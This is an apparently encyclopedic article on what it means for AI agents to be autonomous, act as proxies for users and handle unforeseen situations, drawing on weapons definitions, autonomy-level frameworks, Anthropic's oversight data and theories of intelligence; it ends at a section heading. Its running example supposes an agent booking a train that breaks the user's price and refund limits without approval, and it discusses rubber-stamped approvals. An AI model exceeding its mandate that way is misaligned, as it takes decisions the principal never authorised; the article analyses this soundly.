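# Autonomy, unanticipated situations and AI as a proxy for human decisions

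## What is the puzzle about autonomous AI that decides for people?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or buying things, in pursuit of a goal someone gave it. An ordinary chatbot can recommend a hotel, but an AI agent can also book it. The user normally states the goal in everyday language. The developers supply a memory, a web browser, control of a computer, and the code that connects these to the model, which engineers together call "scaffolding". The agent can then make a plan, try a step, check the result and plan again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research, gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that searches the web, develops software and buys things online.

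People who write about autonomous AI systems tend to say that they work without continuous human input, cope with situations nobody foresaw, and stand in for people who would otherwise have decided for themselves. Each description is reasonable on its own, but it is much less clear that one system can satisfy all three in a single decision.

In engineering, to call a system autonomous is mostly to say that nobody has to stand over it. The definition in IEEE's *Autonomy*, an overview from the engineers' professional association, is the capacity to perform tasks and make decisions "without requiring continuous human direction". The word "continuous" matters. A person still sets the goal at the start and may inspect the result at the end, and only the stream of instructions in between drops out. This capacity also comes in degrees, since one system may manage a short task in tidy surroundings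 and another a long task in messy ones. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, use the term "operational autonomy" and insist that nobody should confuse it with moral or legal agency. (Philosophers often mean something more demanding by autonomy, namely acting on ends or principles of one's own, and whether a machine needs that to deserve the word is a dispute of its own.)

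A system can run unattended without being autonomous. A bank's standing order pays the rent every month without human input, but it keeps paying after the tenant has moved out. This is automation, in which a machine executes a fixed procedure and gets it right only as long as the world matches what the programmer had in mind. An autonomous system, according to IEEE, monitors itself and its surroundings, works out which actions suit its current goals, and changes course when something unexpected happens. Many people would call that ability intelligence, or at least a good part of it. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an "AI agent" as an AI that both performs tasks adaptively where the outcomes are uncertain and does so with little or no human oversight. Engineers can test automation exhaustively because they know beforehand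 what it will do, but software that can respond in new ways needs other methods of checking.

Calling an AI system a proxy describes its relationship to a person. A proxy is someone or something that represents another party and acts in that party's place, such as a person sent to vote for a shareholder who cannot attend a meeting. (Statisticians use "proxy measure" in a different sense, for a quantity that substitutes for one they cannot observe.) The principal is the party for whom the proxy decides. The mandate is what the principal has authorised, expressly or by implication, and the proxy's discretion is the range of choices that the mandate leaves open. A proxy told to vote for the merger has almost no discretion, while one told to "vote as you think best" has a great deal. Komaitis and Chowdhury apply the idea of a principal to software, writing that the human remains the principal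 while the software exercises delegated authority. They ask who authorised the AI agent, to do what, for how long, and whether that person can withdraw the permission.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma treats AI systems as both autonomous and proxies for humans. Thoma considers self-driving cars, trading programs in financial markets, nursing robots and robot teachers. These systems "make decisions without continuous human input", some of them with severe harm at stake, but they lack the kind of agency that would make them morally responsible for what they do. Thoma therefore proposes to understand them as proxies that extend the agency of the humans for whom they act. The hope is that the machine will decide roughly as well as a typical person in its position, or better, with humans judging what counts as better.

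Thoma asks whether the machine is a proxy for its individual user or for the designers and regulators who control many machines at once. Thoma's paper concentrates on cases where the machine can assign exact probabilities to the outcomes of its choices. A car estimating whether a cyclist will swerve might be able to do this, but an AI agent is less able to when its instructions don't cover what has just happened.

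### The cancelled flight

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to book a refundable flight for under 400 euros, then goes offline and can't be reached. A strike cancels all flights, and the only way left to arrive on time is a train, which costs 460 euros and is non-refundable.

Before the strike, the arrangement was not puzzling. The user had asked the AI agent to buy a refundable flight for under 400 euros and let it choose the airline, departure time and seat. If the agent bought a ticket for the 7.15 rather than the 9.40, the user might grumble but would hardly deny having authorised the purchase.

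The train breaks every term the user set. It is not a flight, it is not refundable, and it costs at least 60 euros more than the user allowed. Its only advantage is that it arrives on time, which is presumably why the user wanted a flight. But the same instruction could have come from a lawyer due in court, who would pay 1,000 euros without hesitating, or from a student with 410 euros in the bank. The user might even have asked for a refundable ticket because they half expected to cancel.

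Doing nothing also imposes an outcome on the user. If the AI agent buys no ticket, the user arrives late or not at all, and they did not choose that any more than they chose the train.

A simpler program would raise none of these questions. A script that filters for "flight", "refundable" and "under 400 euros" would return an empty list after the strike. That would be little help to the traveller, but nobody would wonder whose decision the empty list was. The question comes up only for software that can consider options outside the filters, such as the train.

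### Whose decision is it?

Suppose the AI agent books the train. The user never made that decision. The user had not weighed 460 euros against a late arrival, agreed to give up the refund, or thought about trains. The user did decide to hand over the task, but that decision can't cover everything the agent does as a result, or it would also cover booking a private jet. It must have limits, and the train exceeds the ones the user stated. If the decision to book the train is not the user's, it may be the AI agent's or that of the company that built it, or conceivably nobody's.

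Now suppose instead that the AI agent only repeats what the user had already decided. Then the decision is plainly the user's, but it is unclear in what sense the AI agent is autonomous or intelligent, since it does no more than the standing order that pays the rent. And because the user's decision didn't cover strikes, the AI agent has nothing to repeat when a strike happens, which is when the user most needs help.

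Perhaps the user would have chosen the train, but the user didn't make that decision. The AI agent had to work out what the user would have chosen from one short instruction and any other information it had about them, weighing a late arrival against 60 euros and a lost refund. That looks a good deal like judgement, but it could be the agent's own judgement or a prediction of the user's, and the ticket would be the same in both cases.

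Human assistants regularly face such situations, and few employers find them puzzling. The assistant chose the train on the employer's behalf, and the employer can thank or scold the assistant for it. This works because a human assistant can answer for a choice, while Thoma is writing about machines that cannot. Komaitis and Chowdhury add that, unlike a human assistant, an AI agent typically has a company that builds and manages it, which makes the company a third party to the relationship from the start. The company may have its own stake in the outcome. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Meta, the owner of Facebook, plans to charge businesses a fee when its AI agent Muse helps them complete a sale. If an AI agent earned its maker a fee on the train ticket, the user could fairly wonder about the choice, even if the train was the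 right one.

Asking the user would help a lot when the user can be reached. An AI agent that sends one message about the strike and the train still works without *continuous* input, so it can still count as autonomous in the engineers' sense, and if the user replies "yes", the decision is clearly the user's. Some products rely on this kind of approval. According to *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026), Muse can prepare purchases for the user to approve, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets eligible users pay through an AI agent. The traveller in the example is offline, so they would have to give approval in advance, for a situation they had not thought of.

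### How much people already hand over

The example has become realistic. Meta released Muse, which can browse the web, send emails and book travel, on 8 September 2026. By 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, Osmonbekov reported. A quarter of adopters use it daily, most commonly for shopping, and the average purchase is over 200 dollars. On 29 September OpenAI unveiled "dots", AI agents whose tasks include making travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

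The Muse figures come from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, speaking to financial analysts, and setting up an AI agent is very different from letting it book a trip. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands*, looked at analyst calls held by companies that would receive such bookings and found that they have seen very few. In the week of Halloween, AI agents booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries, out of 320 million rides and deliveries combined. These numbers are limited evidence, since a customer needs a median of 50 seconds to order an Uber and has little to gain by delegating it. Airbnb's experience is more relevant to travel. The company takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called the share that comes through AI agents "non-material". He explained that people enjoy choosing and want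 to look at photos, compare homes and decide together with their travel companions.

Surveys also show that people are reluctant to let AI act for them. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a June 2026 survey of 7,675 American adults. In the survey, 8% used AI agents and 40% would let one take on at least one everyday task. The 40% figure deserves some caution because it includes anyone who picked even one task from a list, and because the public relations firm behind the survey sells services that help brands appear in AI answers. The figures for individual tasks are more informative. Booking a restaurant was the most popular, at 12%, and only 5% would let an AI agent buy a car.

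Some of the reluctance seems to be about the deciding itself. In a Bank of America survey that Sataua reports, 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI tools for holiday shopping in 2026, up from 49% a year earlier. These are intentions, and the bank has no data on whether shoppers are using AI less. Colleen Kirk, a professor of marketing, told *Fortune* that choosing a present gives the shopper a sense of ownership, which AI can take away: "It's like the AI owns the process rather than me." Kirk is describing shoppers who pay for something they don't quite recognise as their own choice. The traveller might feel the same about the 460 euros, although gifts are a special case and plenty of travellers would be delighted to find the train already booked.

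The question matters now, even with few bookings so far, because companies are already working out the rules for these transactions. Meta and partners including Shopify and Walmart are developing a Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a consumer's AI agent can deal securely with a business's AI agent. Komaitis and Chowdhury describe other proposals that would tie an AI agent's identity to a verifiable record of what somebody authorised it to do. Such a record can easily include a price limit. But a railway selling the last seat on a train would also need to know whether an AI agent authorised to buy a 400-euro flight may buy that seat instead, which is harder to record.

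## Is a system autonomous if it works without continuous human input?

A system that works without continuous human input is autonomous by the definition that governments use most. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) compared this with the original 2012 directive and found that the department had changed the definition only by deleting the word "human" before "operator". *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes this as the predominant view of autonomous weapons and notes that it covers mundane equipment that has existed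 for decades.

The department counts "operator-supervised" weapons as autonomous, so a weapon can meet this definition while someone watches it and can stop it, provided it can carry on without them. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that officials and commentators keep citing a US requirement for a human in the loop, when no such requirement exists. The department instead requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon can't complete an attack within the limits its commander intended, it must break off or get more input from the operator.

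The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to civilian software. It covers systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy". *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes the Act's explanation that such systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". This is a weak requirement, so the Act excludes ordinary software by also requiring that a system infer how to produce its outputs. The paper also quotes 2005 guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, which reserves "fully autonomous" for a system "expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention", so even a fully autonomous system in this sense works within a scope that someone else defines.

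### More demanding definitions

In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the same US department, set a much stricter requirement. It said that a system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action to accomplish goals" (quoted in Roff, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*), based on its own knowledge and understanding of the world, itself and the situation. Composing is the difficult part, since a system that picks from a list its programmers wrote is only selecting. Heather Roff, who worked for years on autonomous weapons, interprets the board's definition as requiring some form of intelligence, and in an interview with the Carnegie Council put the requirement at close to human level.

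The British Ministry of Defence took a similar view in 2011, when it wrote that an autonomous system can understand "higher level intent and direction". Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* criticises this as unrealistic, since it seems to require something near self-awareness. That criticism is less convincing now. An AI agent that works out that the traveller cared about arriving on time, not about flying as such, is responding to something like higher-level intent, and we can see that without settling whether the agent is self-aware.

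ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, defines an autonomous system as one that can modify its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. Almost nothing on the market would qualify. A driverless taxi, for example, would have to be able to switch to parcel delivery on its own initiative. The same standard defines an *automated* system as one that functions without human intervention under specified conditions, which is nearly the same as the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous system. A manufacturer could therefore correctly describe the same machine as autonomous to the US military and as automated to a standards committee.

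In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on what its designer already knew instead of on what it perceives and learns. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear. After a month in the same living room, it is more autonomous than on the day it arrived, even though its owner's involvement has not changed.

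Philosophers use the word in an older sense. It comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Greek writers applied it to cities that made their own laws. Kant moved the idea to the individual will, and later philosophers have mostly asked whether people act on ends they would endorse on reflection. Self-government of this kind has little to do with supervision. A night watchman who follows the company's rota alone for eight hours is not self-governing because nobody is there, and a patient who consults three doctors before deciding on surgery may be entirely so. (Whether a machine without self-government can still act as somebody's proxy is a separate matter.)

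Section 238(g) of the 2019 US defence authorisation act also mixes autonomy with intelligence. The first part of its five-part definition of artificial intelligence covers any artificial system that performs tasks under "varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or that can learn from experience and improve when it receives data. Congress thus treated the absence of oversight as part of what makes a system intelligent, but only when circumstances are also hard to predict. Neither condition applies to a system that learns, which counts as AI even if a person checks everything it does.

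### Four systems under six definitions

To make the definitions easier to compare, the table applies them to a thermostat, a tax program, a driverless taxi that serves a fixed part of a city, and an AI agent like the one looking for the traveller's flight. The tax program is Roff's example, in which a user clicks "married" and the software applies the rules its programmers wrote for married people. The Pentagon's definition is about weapons, but the table extends it to these other systems. The verdicts are interpretations of each definition's wording, and a different reading could change a few of them.

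| Definition | Thermostat | Tax program | Driverless taxi | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operates without human intervention (Directive 3000.09, AI Act) | Yes | Only while it calculates | Yes | Yes, until it asks for something |
| Composes and selects courses of action from its own understanding (Defense Science Board) | No | No | Yes, if its model of the road counts as understanding | Yes, with the same proviso |
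| Can change its own goal or domain of use (ISO/IEC 22989) | No | No | No | Not by design |
| Relies on experience over built-in knowledge (Russell and Norvig) | No, unless it learns the household's habits | No | Partly | Partly |
| Copes with unpredictable circumstances without significant oversight (section 238(g), as part of a definition of AI) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if nobody supervises it |
| Governs itself (philosophy) | No | No | No | No, or at least nobody has shown that it does |

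The thermostat is autonomous only under the minimal definition. The tax program is far more complicated than the thermostat but less autonomous under that definition, because its user has to keep answering questions.

The "partly" entries come from how developers train these systems. A driverless taxi learns to drive from data, but its makers may freeze what it has learned before they put it on the road. Roff describes this practice and notes that even broad definitions of autonomy don't seem to require continued learning after release. The textbook's criterion leaves open whether the training data counts as the taxi's experience or as knowledge that the designers built in. The booking agent is similar, although it also reads web pages and checks results as it works. When it discovers the strike, it relies on what it has just perceived, since no programmer told it about the strike.

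Whether the AI agent counts as autonomous under the ISO definition depends on how its goal is described. The traveller's instruction mentioned a flight. If the goal was a flight, an agent that buys a train ticket has changed its own goal and is autonomous in the strictest engineering sense. If the goal was to arrive on time, the agent has changed only the means.

### Roff's objection

Roff argues that the minimal definition erases the difference between automation and autonomy. Roff points out that people had automation long before they had computers. A steam engine, for example, runs without anybody moving the pistons, so it would count as autonomous if autonomy only meant that no operator intervenes.

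The Pentagon's own directive, which excludes mines by name, gives some support to this. A mine with a pressure fuse needs no further intervention from an operator once it is armed. The definition alone would leave open whether the mine "selects" the person who steps on it, but the exclusion means the department doesn't have to settle that question.

A regulator could fairly defend the definition, despite the missing distinction, as a way of deciding which weapons need review. People worry about such weapons because no person is present at the moment of firing, and a crude weapon might deserve more worry than a clever one. But the definition doesn't explain how an AI agent differs from a standing order, and its vagueness has caused problems in the weapons debate as well. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers, write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous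 Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that this year's rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic arose partly from the use of different terms. Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon prefers "autonomous weapon systems". According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, also favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

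People sometimes defend the minimal definition by applying it to functions instead of whole machines. A car that parks itself has an autonomous parking function, even though a person drives it the rest of the time. This approach lets regulators single out the functions they care about, as the Pentagon does with selecting and engaging targets. But it only identifies which functions run without human input and still doesn't distinguish autonomous functions from merely automatic ones, so the tax program's arithmetic would count as autonomous too.

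Horowitz and Kahn prefer to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. They write that people should ask "How autonomous is it?" instead of wanting a yes or no. Their history of the subject starts in 1916 with John Hays Hammond Jr.'s "electric dog", a light-chasing machine that Hammond hoped would lead to self-guiding torpedoes. It would be odd to put that machine and a modern drone in the same class without distinguishing their degrees of autonomy.

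But this depends on what the scale measures. If it measures the absence of people, a standing order that pays the rent for years without human input belongs at the top, well above an AI agent that reports back every half hour. Roff found automation confused with autonomy in official use. The US road safety agency's scale for self-driving cars described its bottom level as "no automation" in the heading and "zero autonomy" in the explanation. Horowitz and Kahn avoid this problem because their scale measures how much discretion a weapon has in choosing and attacking targets. The electric dog had practically none, since it could only turn towards the light. Treating autonomy as a matter of degree does answer Roff, but only because its best defenders have given up the minimal definition.

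A definition of autonomy can also require that a system work without intervention in complex or varied conditions. NIST's 2005 guidance graded autonomy by the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment, and the highest level of the standard scale for self-driving cars has no limit on where the car can drive. On this view, the thermostat is less autonomous than the taxi because it responds only to a temperature reading, while the taxi has to handle cyclists, roadworks and fog. This seems close to what people mean when they call the taxi autonomous but not the thermostat.

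Handling varied situations is a sign of autonomy only when those situations go beyond what the designers provided for. The tax program handles households with every combination of marriages, children, pensions and second jobs, but it does so by rules that somebody wrote in advance. When the tax code changes, as Roff points out, a person has to rewrite the software.

Roff's definition is more modest than the Defense Science Board's. In the Carnegie Council interview, Roff said that an autonomous system does something by itself and has some freedom of action in doing it, even if that freedom is "quite bounded and narrow". The thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it has only one thing to do at any given temperature. An AI agent with permission to choose between the 7.15 and the 9.40 does. Freedom here has to mean that the instructions leave several options open and the machine chooses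 one by working out which serves the goal better. If it meant unpredictability, a thermostat that flipped a coin would qualify. Autonomy therefore depends on discretion, which a principal can widen or narrow.

### Autonomy as a design decision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) build a framework for developers on the idea that people can set a machine's autonomy. They define an AI agent as more autonomous the less its developers designed it to involve the user, and they describe five levels by the user's role in each.

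At level 1 the user is an *operator*, who does the planning and calls on the AI agent for help. At level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. Both the user and the agent plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any point. At level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent leads but asks the user for preferences and feedback. At level 4 the user is an *approver*, who hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs permission for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an *observer*, who can read a log and whose only control is an emergency off-switch.

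Feng and colleagues describe how a system with the same model, tools and computer would handle one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, at each of the five levels. The differences can be small. For example, before writing the final report, the level 3 version might ask what the user wants from it, while the level 4 version picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

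The difference is larger for the stranded traveller. A level 3 AI agent would ask whether time or money mattered more, a level 4 agent would propose the train and wait for approval, and a level 5 agent would buy the ticket or decide against it. If the traveller is offline, level 3 and level 4 agents are both left waiting for an answer. An agent that goes ahead anyway is in effect acting at level 5.

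Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from *agency*, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. (They use "intention" loosely, for whatever sets an action going, and make no claim about moral agency.) An AI agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it may still have high autonomy if it runs in the background all day, processing thousands of sums that nobody checks. Another AI agent might have more agency but less autonomy, because it has a web browser, a code editor and access to the user's files but stops for feedback at every turn. Developers can therefore limit a risky system either by taking away its tools or by making it ask for feedback more often.

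The claim that autonomy is a design decision is partly convincing. A developer can make a very capable AI agent request permission before every purchase, or let a weak one run unattended if the task is simple enough. But developers don't control whether users read the requests. Feng and colleagues raise this problem when they ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" at level 4. A user who taps "approve" forty times a day without looking is effectively an observer, even if the system is designed to make them an approver.

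Their proposed test also depends on capability. In what they call an *assisted evaluation*, an AI agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a fixed pass mark, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, a user gives it a little more help in each round until it passes, and the amount of help determines its level. An AI agent that can't proceed without approval would fail the first round, so the test does reflect the agent's design. But switching to a stronger model and changing nothing else could also raise the agent's level, which is awkward for a framework that treats autonomy and capability as independent.

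Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could use these levels to issue *autonomy certificates*, each giving the highest level at which an AI agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. Developers would have to submit evidence, and renew the certificate whenever the tools or the environment changed. A certificate alone would not settle how dangerous a system is. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself, which may look riskier than a level 4 agent that can't. But if the level 4 agent needs only a single click of approval to do the same, the risks are similar.

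Roff's objection still applies to the underlying definition of autonomy. A standing order needs no user involvement, so that definition alone would put it at level 5. Feng and colleagues exclude it by restricting the levels to AI agents, which contain at least one AI model. Their framework therefore relies on the AI requirement to distinguish autonomy from automation.

### Measuring autonomy

Cihon and colleagues assessed autonomy by examining source code, which avoids running a possibly dangerous system. They studied AutoGen, a free framework for building AI agents, and ten applications that use it. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it can reach, how freely its components interact, whether it consults a human, and how well people can monitor it. Some ratings depend largely on a single AutoGen parameter,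 which controls whether the software asks a person after every step, only about when to stop, or never.

Eight of the ten applications received the highest rating for actions, and seven never consult the user. The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed about as well on human consultation (0.65) but much less on actions (0.30), partly because developers can add tools of their own that are hard to assess from the code.

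Ten applications are a small sample, and code can't show what an AI agent does when something unexpected happens. The rating also includes what Feng and colleagues would call agency. Their example of a calculator that runs all day without supervision would score high for never consulting anyone and low for what it can do, so the two groups would disagree about how autonomous it is. Neither is wrong, because Cihon and colleagues want to know how much damage an unsupervised system could do, which depends partly on its tools.

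The largest body of evidence on AI agents in use comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and a programming agent called Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) combines records of Claude Code with a sample of 998,481 actions by AI agents that other companies run on Claude. One measure is how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

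Anthropic calls time without human input an imperfect measure, since a faster model finishes sooner without being any less independent. A more basic problem, in line with Roff's objection, is that this time goes up both when an AI agent does something ambitious and when it has frozen. Anthropic reports that 17% of people's interruptions of Claude Code were because it was slow, hanging or doing too much.

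Records of how people supervise Claude Code are more informative. The product asks for approval of each action unless the user switches this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking every step and start watching for trouble. This seems plausible, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction.

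Claude Code also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how autonomous an AI agent is in practice. This fits the evidence better than the view that autonomy is purely a design decision, because different users supervised the same software to quite different degrees.

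Among the actions of other companies' AI agents, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of human involvement are probably lower. However, a customer's staff might review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can easily test the results, and the data cover only one company's models.

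Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) uses a better measure. It analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

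Counting decisions comes much closer to what Roff was asking for than counting minutes, because neither a frozen program nor a standing order makes decisions. The counts also rose with the amount of unsupervised work. Each user message set off about eight actions when the user controlled execution, and about 16 when Claude controlled the planning. Messages from people who knew their subject well set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices, which suggests that an AI agent's autonomy depends partly on how clearly its principal can say what they want.

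One weakness of the method is that it relies on a model to classify which decisions are meaningful. Another is that it counts all those decisions equally, so the choice of a programming language has the same weight as the choice of a file. By the study's division, picking the 7.15 over the 9.40 would be execution, while giving up on the flight and taking the train would be planning, which people mostly kept for themselves. But the study covered only interactive sessions, in which the user was available to answer questions.

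## Is intelligence the ability to handle unanticipated situations?

A situation is unanticipated only if a particular party failed to anticipate it. With an AI agent that books travel, that party could be the developers, the agent or the traveller who gave the instruction, and a situation that one of them didn't anticipate may be familiar to another.

The strike that cancelled the traveller's flight counts as unanticipated only because the traveller's instruction, to buy a refundable flight for under 400 euros, doesn't cover it. Airline staff go on strike regularly, so the developers of a booking product would almost certainly have thought about cancellations, and the model has probably read thousands of news reports about strikes during its training.

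Suppose there is no strike, but overnight the airline replaces its booking page with an auction in which passengers bid for seats. The developers never imagined this, and the AI agent has seen nothing like it. The traveller's instruction still covers the situation completely. If the AI agent wins a refundable seat for 380 euros, it has done what the traveller asked.

A situation can also be new to the AI agent but not to its developers, or the other way around. Developers might write a rule for what to do when volcanic ash closes an airport, and a particular agent might run for years before it needs that rule. Or the training data might include the refund terms of a small regional railway, which no developer has read.

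In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) names two of these cases. A system shows *system-centric generalisation* when it handles something it has not met before, and *developer-aware generalisation* when its developer has not met it either. An AI agent that applies the volcanic ash rule for the first time shows only the system-centric kind, because its developers had already worked out what to do.

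Chollet has no term for a situation that the principal's instructions don't cover. A test of intelligence doesn't need one, because the tester decides which answers are right, regardless of anyone's unstated wishes. For a proxy, though, this is the most important kind of unanticipated situation.

How new a situation is also depends on how precisely one describes it. The developers foresaw flights with times and prices, though not a 7.15 flight for 312 euros on that particular Tuesday. Chollet would call this a known unknown, like a new photograph for software that has learned to tell cats from dogs. Unknown unknowns are harder to handle. One of Chollet's examples of handling them, borrowed from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is a robot that can walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.

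Designers have to leave such situations open. *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, points out that autonomous systems take on tasks so complex that nobody can explicitly program the right behaviour for each situation. As a result, even the developers can't always predict what the system will do.

### Definitions based on novelty

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter start from definitions by psychologists, such as W. V. Bingham's "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". They note that these definitions often mention learning and adaptation, which would be pointless in a world without surprises. They summarize intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

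To make this exact, they imagine a system and an environment that take turns. The system acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well things are going. The system's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, defined as the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far. μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula adds up the system's expected rewards across all these environments, giving simple environments more weight than complex ones.

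Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about a millionth. Specialized systems therefore score low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, earns a very high reward in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations.

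The formula covers an infinite list of environments, so no designer could prepare a system for all of them. The system has to act to find out which one it is in. This is how the formula accounts for novelty, although it has no term for novelty itself.

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to link intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The traveller's case gives some reason to doubt the appeal, because the simplest account of what the traveller wants is the instruction read literally, which is no help after the strike.

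Nobody can calculate a system's score, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition and not a test. They planned to look for practical approximations in later work.

Chollet objects to putting all possible minds on a single scale. Human intelligence is itself specialised. People would struggle, for example, to find their way through a four-dimensional maze. Legg and Hutter concede that people might not score especially well on their measure. Chollet argues that intelligence is always relative to some range of tasks, and that the range people deal with is the only one we can sensibly assess at present.

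Chollet also rejects skill as a measure of intelligence, because with enough training data or built-in knowledge, developers can make a system excel at almost any one task while it remains useless at everything else. We can safely infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for other things. A chess program may instead play well because of its training data or built-in knowledge. In that case, Chollet argues, the intelligence belongs to the researchers who wrote the program.

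Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He takes into account what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the tasks depart from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks not known in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

In the formal version of Chollet's definition, the "intelligent system" is whatever does the learning. For each task it produces a "skill program", a frozen copy of its abilities at that moment. The training process that creates a game-playing network would count as the intelligent system, and the finished network only as its product. This makes the definition awkward to apply to AI agents, whose developers often freeze the model before release. But a frozen model can still work things out during a task by keeping notes and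 revising them, and the definition seems to allow that to count as learning.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, presents a view that seems about right: it is doubtful that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to learning efficiently, but hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it.

The computer scientist Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describes intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that such a system has limited memory and processing time, must work in real time, and must be open to tasks that nobody specified before building it. This fits the AI agent after the strike more closely than the other definitions do. The agent may have ten minutes before the last seat is taken, and it has only one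 sentence describing what the traveller wants.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) explains that adaptation in Wang's sense is more about effort than outcome, so a system can make the best use of what it has, fail, and still be intelligent. Legg and Hutter illustrate a similar point with a game. Someone lays twenty 10-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after every "yes". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says "yes" at once, and the questioner, who had planned this from the start, shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said "no" and survived.

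Crosby and Shevlin, replying to Wang in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), would give success a slightly larger role, which they think fits better with how we talk about animals and human experts. People who hire an expert generally expect results. But it would be unfair to judge a single decision by how it turned out. Buying the train ticket may still have been intelligent even if the railway workers also walk out an hour later.

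### Intelligence without novelty

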